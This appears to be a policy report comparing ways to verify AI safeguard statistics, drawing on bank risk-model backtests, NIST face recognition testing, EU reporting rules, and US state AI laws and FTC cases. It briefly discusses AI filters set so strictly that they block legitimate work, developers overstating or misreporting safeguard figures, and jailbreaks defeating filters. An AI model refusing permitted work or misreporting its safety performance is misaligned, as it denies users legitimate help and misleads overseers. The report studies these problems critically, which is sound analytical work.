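The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion on each obligation. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has to respond to the auditor's recommendations, normally within a month, and explain any that it doesn't follow.

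This kind of audit can catch arithmetic mistakes and missing reports. It is much less useful when the law leaves the main term undefined, because the auditor has to judge the figure largely by the platform's own definition. In the example, an auditor could correctly confirm the 0.4%, but a rival platform with a more accurate filter could publish 5% and receive the same audit opinion.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. But the Act requires platforms to report their error rate without setting a limit on it, so measuring mistakes thoroughly mostly makes a platform look worse.

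### Scanning private messages

A temporary EU law passed in 2021 had the same problem with higher stakes. It let email and messaging services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material despite EU privacy rules. In return, providers had to report the number and ratio of false positives for each technology they used. A false positive can expose someone's private photos to strangers or lead to a police investigation, so whether the scanning is justified depends heavily on the error rate.

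Providers scan in several stages, and the law didn't specify at which stage to count errors. Suppose a service scans 10 million images and its software flags 1,000, of which 50 are innocent. Staff catch 40 of those 50 and send the other 960 images to the authorities. The false-positive rate could be 5% of flags, about 1% of reports or 0.0005% of images scanned. The first is most useful for judging the software and the second for judging the risk of a wrongful investigation, while the third mainly makes the system look good. A company whose staff don't check every flag might be able to report only the third.

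When the Commission reviewed the law in December 2023, it had trouble comparing the figures because providers had reported them in different ways. It found no sign that the scanning was disproportionate, but concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer on proportionality, the main question the reports should have helped to settle. Legislators still extended the law the following year.

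Much of this would have been prevented by a page of definitions in 2021 covering the stage at which to count errors and who decides that a flag was wrong. Adding definitions later is harder because companies have already built their record-keeping around their own definitions and may not have kept the data needed to recalculate old figures.

### How supervisors test banks' risk models

Banks make a safety claim that is unusually easy to check. A bank with a large trading business uses its own model to estimate its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. The estimate affects how much capital the bank must hold against its trades, so a low estimate saves the bank money.

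In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, published rules for checking a bank's model for estimating its losses. Supervisors count the days in the last 250 trading days, about a year, on which the bank lost more than it had estimated. Up to four such days put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

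If the model is right and the days are independent, the number of breaches follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k\text{ breaches})=\binom{250}{k}0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k}$$

The chance of no breaches is $0.99^{250}$, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four breaches are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Added together, these give a sound model an 89.2% chance of being in the green zone. Repeating the calculation for a model whose losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days shows how well the test detects a bad model.

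| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Sound model (1%) | Bad model (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The red zone is very strong evidence that a model is flawed, since a sound model lands there about once in 4,000 years. The green zone is weak evidence that a model is sound, because one that is breached twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of landing there. The yellow zone exists because supervisors can't reliably distinguish these two kinds of model using 250 days of data. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% poses the same problem.

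The consequences grow with the number of breaches. Under the 1996 rules, the capital requirement was normally three times the bank's average estimate, adjusted to a ten-day period. Five breaches raised the multiplier to 3.4, nine raised it to 3.85, and ten or more raised it to 4. (Later rules use lower multipliers but keep the three zones.)

These penalties were arguably too small to stop banks from gaining by understating their risk. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its value at risk by about 12% doubles its breach rate from 1% to 2%. This raises its average multiplier from about 3.05 to 3.32. But the multiplier applies to an estimate that is 12% lower, so on average the bank needs about 4% less capital than an honest one. The rules rely on supervisors to deter understatement in other ways, such as questioning the model or withdrawing permission to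 use it.

Some banks have instead greatly overstated their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found only two breaches in 7,354 trading days at six large Canadian banks, when accurate 1% estimates would have produced about 74. The banks may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a breach. Supervisors had little reason to object, since the banks held more capital as a result, but the published figures were poor estimates of a 1% loss. An AI developer that faces penalties only for missed harm might similarly set its filters so strictly that they block much legitimate work.

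The test was least reliable in crises. Models fitted to calm years underestimated how far markets could fall, and bad days came in clusters. A clean record in 2006 showed only that a bank's model had worked that year. In 2008, some large banks, including UBS, had dozens of breaches, which showed that their models were wrong, but only after the losses had begun.

When markets fell sharply in March 2020, many banks again had a burst of breaches. The automatic penalties would have raised capital requirements just when regulators wanted banks to keep lending. The EU therefore let supervisors disregard breaches from 2020 and 2021 that didn't result from faults in the model. There was a good case for this, since even a sound model will fail on a few extraordinary days. But if supervisors excuse breaches whenever markets are extraordinary, the penalty mostly applies to errors in ordinary times,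 even though extraordinary losses are the ones that can bring down a bank.

A safeguard's record has the same weakness. A filter may perform as claimed for months, then fail hundreds of times in a week because someone posts a new jailbreak. Those failures aren't independent, and the average failure rate from the earlier months doesn't predict them.

### Face recognition tests on hidden photographs

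The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs its own tests of face recognition software, without relying on vendors' data. Vendors send NIST working software in a standard format, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs such as visa pictures, police mugshots and images from border crossings. The vendors never see the test photographs, so they can't train on them or drop the difficult ones.

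Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives a similarity score, and a threshold decides whether they count as the same person. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A vendor could make either rate look excellent by moving the threshold. NIST prevents this by fixing the false-match rate, for example at one in a million, and comparing the products' false non-match rates at that setting.

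One in a million sounds impossibly rare to measure, but every photograph can be compared with every other. Photographs of 10,000 different people provide

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 9{,}999}{2}\approx 50\text{ million comparisons}$$

At a rate of one in a million, about 50 of these comparisons would be false matches. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because one unusually average-looking face may match many others. That makes the estimate less precise than one from 50 million separate pairs of people, but still far better than any estimate an outsider could get by testing a few hundred faces.

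The records also include the identity of the person in each photograph. Some of these labels are wrong, but deciding whether two photographs show the same person doesn't require the kind of debate specialists have over whether a virology question is harmful.

The false-match rate for a single comparison can mislead someone who uses the software to search a large database. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match and the database contains a million people, a search for someone who isn't in it has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. Software built for searching can adjust for the size of the database. NIST tests single comparisons and database searches separately.

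Its best-known result came from comparing error rates across demographic groups. In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. A vendor could have truthfully claimed a very low average rate even if its product produced far more false matches for, say, elderly women from West Africa. The best algorithms had much smaller differences, so buyers learned that the problem was partly avoidable.

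NIST's influence comes from publishing results under the developers' names, which lets buyers compare products and write a minimum score into their contracts. It doesn't set a pass mark and can't take a product off the market. A developer could submit better software than it sells, as Qihoo did with its antivirus product, so buyers should check that they receive the version NIST tested.

### Why a live AI service is harder to submit

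A face recognition program is a fairly small file that does the same thing every time. Claude or GPT runs on expensive clusters of chips, and a developer would be very reluctant to hand over a model that cost so much to train. Online services were already a problem for NIST's approach in 2019. Its demographic report did not cover Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, because Amazon sold it as an online service, not as a program that a laboratory could run.

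As with audits in secure hardware, the laboratory would need the filters and their settings as well as the model. Even then, it could measure how often the filters block requests from a fixed set, but not how quickly the developer bans someone who keeps attacking.

If the tester sends its questions to the live service instead, the developer receives them, so a secret test set wouldn't stay secret for long. The tester would have to write new questions for every round or trust the developer not to look. Jailbreak tests are even harder, because a good attacker adapts their prompts, which isn't possible with a fixed file.

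Testing the classifiers alone is probably the most practical way to start. They are much smaller than the main model, and a false-positive test needs only a fixed set of harmless exchanges. Developers would worry about attackers stealing a classifier and practising on it, so the tester would need strong security or the sealed hardware described earlier. Classifiers that read the main model's internal activations would be harder to test because they can't run without it.

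### Comparing the four

| Case | Shared definition | Data the company doesn't control | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter | The New York contract defined performance but ignored false alerts | Police records, which left most alerts unresolved | Depended on the city |
| European reports | A duty to report errors, without a definition of the rate | Very little | Fines for breaking the law, but no limit on the error rate |
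| Bank models | One test for every bank | Market prices, which largely determine the losses | Capital requirements rise by a set amount |
| Face recognition | The same rates and thresholds for every product | Hidden photographs with known identities | Public ranking, but no penalty |

Tests of banks and face recognition vendors are more informative, mainly because the correct answers come from outside the company. Testers can compare a bank's loss estimate with the day's trading results, and a vendor's face matches with official records of who is in the picture. Most ShotSpotter alerts can't be checked this way, which is why three years of argument in New York and Chicago didn't settle how accurate it is. Safeguard statistics are more like ShotSpotter's, because somebody has to grade exchanges to establish the correct answers. If the developer does all the grading, a shared definition will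 make its figures easier to compare but not much more trustworthy.

Shared definitions are still the easiest improvement, and the European reports show that they have to come first. Five developers could agree on a unit of analysis and a rule for deciding which blocks were wrong without revealing any secrets. An outside laboratory could then keep a hidden set of graded exchanges, as NIST does with its photographs.

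Consequences are the hardest part to design. Chicago and New York had broadly similar evidence and made opposite decisions, so publishing a bad result doesn't guarantee that a buyer will act on it. Automatic penalties like those for banks are more predictable, but they should depend on errors that an outsider counts, because a developer penalized for every wrong block it found itself would have a good reason to stop looking for them.

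## Legal duties behind published safeguard figures

US laws on frontier AI ban some false statements about risk and require developers to give broad accounts of it, but they don't require developers to publish a false-positive rate, a trigger rate or an attack success rate. A developer that chooses to publish a safeguard figure may be held legally responsible for it under these laws and under older ones that protect customers and investors.

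### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A model trained with less computing power isn't covered, however capable it is. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

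Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in their reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping control. A system card can serve as the report.

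These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to describe their approach to using third parties to assess whether their safeguards work. But the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing, so a developer could apparently report that no outside evaluator took part and still comply. A California Assembly analysis from 2025 shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young audit industry time to grow.

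The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban would probably cover a false claim that a bioweapons filter misses only 2% of harmful requests, because the filter is part of how the developer manages that risk. It probably wouldn't cover a false claim that the same filter blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, because blocking vaccine researchers by mistake isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

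A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer whose dashboard miscounted blocks would probably have a defence if its staff had checked the count with normal care. If nobody had checked it, the developer would find it harder to argue that publishing the figure was reasonable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to this fine.

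### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the provisions on transparency reports, false statements and the good-faith exemption closely follow California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act doesn't give users or investors a right to sue.

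New York's main addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Without a new law, the office could perhaps require every large developer to publish how often its safeguards trigger per request, using the same definition.

Like California's law, the final RAISE Act doesn't require third-party audits. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would provide for outside verifiers to check whether a developer follows its own framework. The last action listed for the bill in FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) is its referral to a Senate committee on May 15.

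Illinois has gone further with an act, signed on July 6, that requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must get access to all necessary materials, and the act is the only US AI law with an audit requirement. The act's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

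An Illinois auditor may still never recalculate a trigger rate, because the audit concerns compliance. A safeguard statistic is likely to matter only if the developer's framework or a required report relies on it. If the framework commits the developer to having an outside laboratory measure a filter's miss rate every quarter, the auditor can check whether that happened, but a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" leaves much less to check.

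### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and document the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

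The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, is more demanding than the US state laws in force. Signatories promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. When testing safeguards, they must examine whether each one works as planned, how someone could get round it and whether it may become less effective later. They record the results in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

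Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks are already well understood, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered unattractive terms. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this in its model report.

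Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the programming interface or deeper access, including to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to a formal request.

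The AI Office could therefore check a developer's claim about jailbreak resistance even if the developer is unwilling. The public sees much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also concentrates on harm that safeguards fail to stop, so it gives customers little help in checking a false-positive rate they doubt.

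### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
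- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same question;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies later agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, so companies may hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish.

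It's unclear from the reported terms whether auditors will examine safeguard statistics. An auditor checking whether a biology filter works would have good reason to measure its miss rate, but could instead rely on the developer's own test results. False positives are less relevant to the accord's purpose. The terms provide for reports to the board but state no duty to publish them. Because the terms require only an "evaluator", OpenAI might use one of its embedded assessments to meet them, and those assessments don't cover its filters' block rates.

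The accord is voluntary. US President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company could give its promise legal force by copying it into its framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. It could then face a penalty in California if it failed to hire the auditor.

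### What companies' own frameworks promise

Much of the US approach therefore depends on what these frameworks contain. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's best practices.

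Independent oversight was especially weak, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for it are "largely absent". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

These scores measure written commitments, so they may understate what companies do. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers unusually deep access to their safeguards. But a developer can stop doing something it never promised to do, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry.

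For anyone hoping to enforce a framework, the wording matters more than the scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. SB 53 was meant to make companies' promises more reliable, but it may also make them vaguer, because it gives companies another reason to use such phrases. A developer that promises quarterly outside tests of its filters can be fined for missing one, but it can hardly violate a promise to "consider" outside tests.

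Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 makes this harder to do unnoticed by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Evidence for advertised performance

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against figures that the AI laws don't cover, including false-positive rates. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the agency has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim, without measuring the product's accuracy itself.

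The FTC has applied this rule to three sellers of AI detection products. The table lists the agency's allegations, which no court tested because all three companies settled.

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | Detects weapons while ignoring harmless items, more accurately than metal detectors | Scanners missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife, and flagged harmless items such as laptops |
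| IntelliVision, face recognition (2024) | Among the most accurate on the market, with no racial or gender bias | No adequate evidence for either claim, and the software wasn't among the 100 best in NIST's tests |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, because the model had been trained for academic writing |

Evolv's case is the closest to a dispute about an AI safeguard, because the company made claims about both missed detections and false alarms. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' detection accuracy or false-alarm rate, and it let some schools cancel their contracts. An AI developer would be making a similar claim if it advertised that its filter catches nearly all misuse and rarely interrupts legitimate work.

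An honest developer could easily make Workado's mistake. A model can do very well on one kind of text and little better than chance on another, so the 98% figure did not indicate how accurate the tool would be for most customers. Similarly, a developer that measured a trigger rate on a small group of early testers and then advertised it to the general public would need evidence that the testers used the product roughly as the public does.

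An outside benchmark helped the FTC in the IntelliVision case, because the agency could compare the company's claim with NIST's published results. No comparable public ranking exists for the false-positive rates of AI developers' filters, so the FTC would have to demand the developer's internal records. It has the power to do this but needs a reason to open an investigation.

None of the three companies paid a fine, although breaking a settlement order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. The orders may still have improved the companies' record-keeping. IntelliVision, for example, must back any future claim about accuracy or bias with competent and reliable testing, and must document that testing.

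### Statements to investors

A developer whose shares trade publicly also has legal duties to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. If its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contained a material falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering could sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They wouldn't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false. The company's directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to ask where an impressive safeguard figure came from.

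Claims elsewhere, such as in a system card or launch post, come under a general ban on securities fraud. Here investors do have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The false statement must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Reporting a trigger rate of 0.07% as 0.05% would rarely be material, but falsely stating that nobody had found a serious bypass could easily be, since a report of such a bypass led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

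The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the main antifraud rule, but half-truths can. A developer that publishes no jailbreak results is therefore safer under that rule than one that publishes the good results and leaves out a bad one. The ruling sensibly limits lawsuits, but it gives a cautious legal department a reason to publish less.

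Warnings about risk can mislead too. Duball quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Such a warning protects a company only if the company isn't hiding something worse. US courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company. Presto had said its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders needed human help. Presto paid no fine.

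Listed companies must have independent accountants audit their financial statements, but those audits don't cover filter statistics. Investors who suspect that a safeguard figure is false usually can't obtain internal records until a judge has found their complaint strong enough to proceed, so they first need evidence from elsewhere, such as a leak, a regulator or an outside test.

### Publishing a figure and letting someone check it

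SB 53 gives some protection to employees who work on serious safety risks and report violations, for example by telling California's Attorney General that the miss rate a developer published for its weapons filter was false. If the developer redacted part of the report containing that figure, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the removed text for five years.

The law does not require the developer to keep the exchanges behind the figure. The Attorney General could still find out what staff wrote about the miss rate, but if the developer keeps traffic for only 30 days, it could meet every publication duty and no longer have the exchanges needed to recount the figure.

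A duty to permit verification would therefore have to begin before anyone suspected a problem. For each published figure, the developer would set aside a random sample of traffic, under strict privacy rules, and record the definition and configuration behind it. An auditor could then examine the sample without the developer's permission for each request. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to choose their own metrics, not just confirm the company's. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that do poor work.

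Such samples would contain private conversations that the developer would otherwise have deleted, and a breach could expose them. For checking a trigger rate, the developer could keep only the times, codes and filter decisions. Checking for missed harm requires the text of the conversations, so lawmakers would have to weigh users' privacy against the value of knowing what the filter let through.

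The Illinois audits could be a good place to try this, since the auditor will have a legal right to the necessary materials. But the first audits are more than a year away, and auditors won't be able to recount figures published in 2026 unless developers have kept the records.
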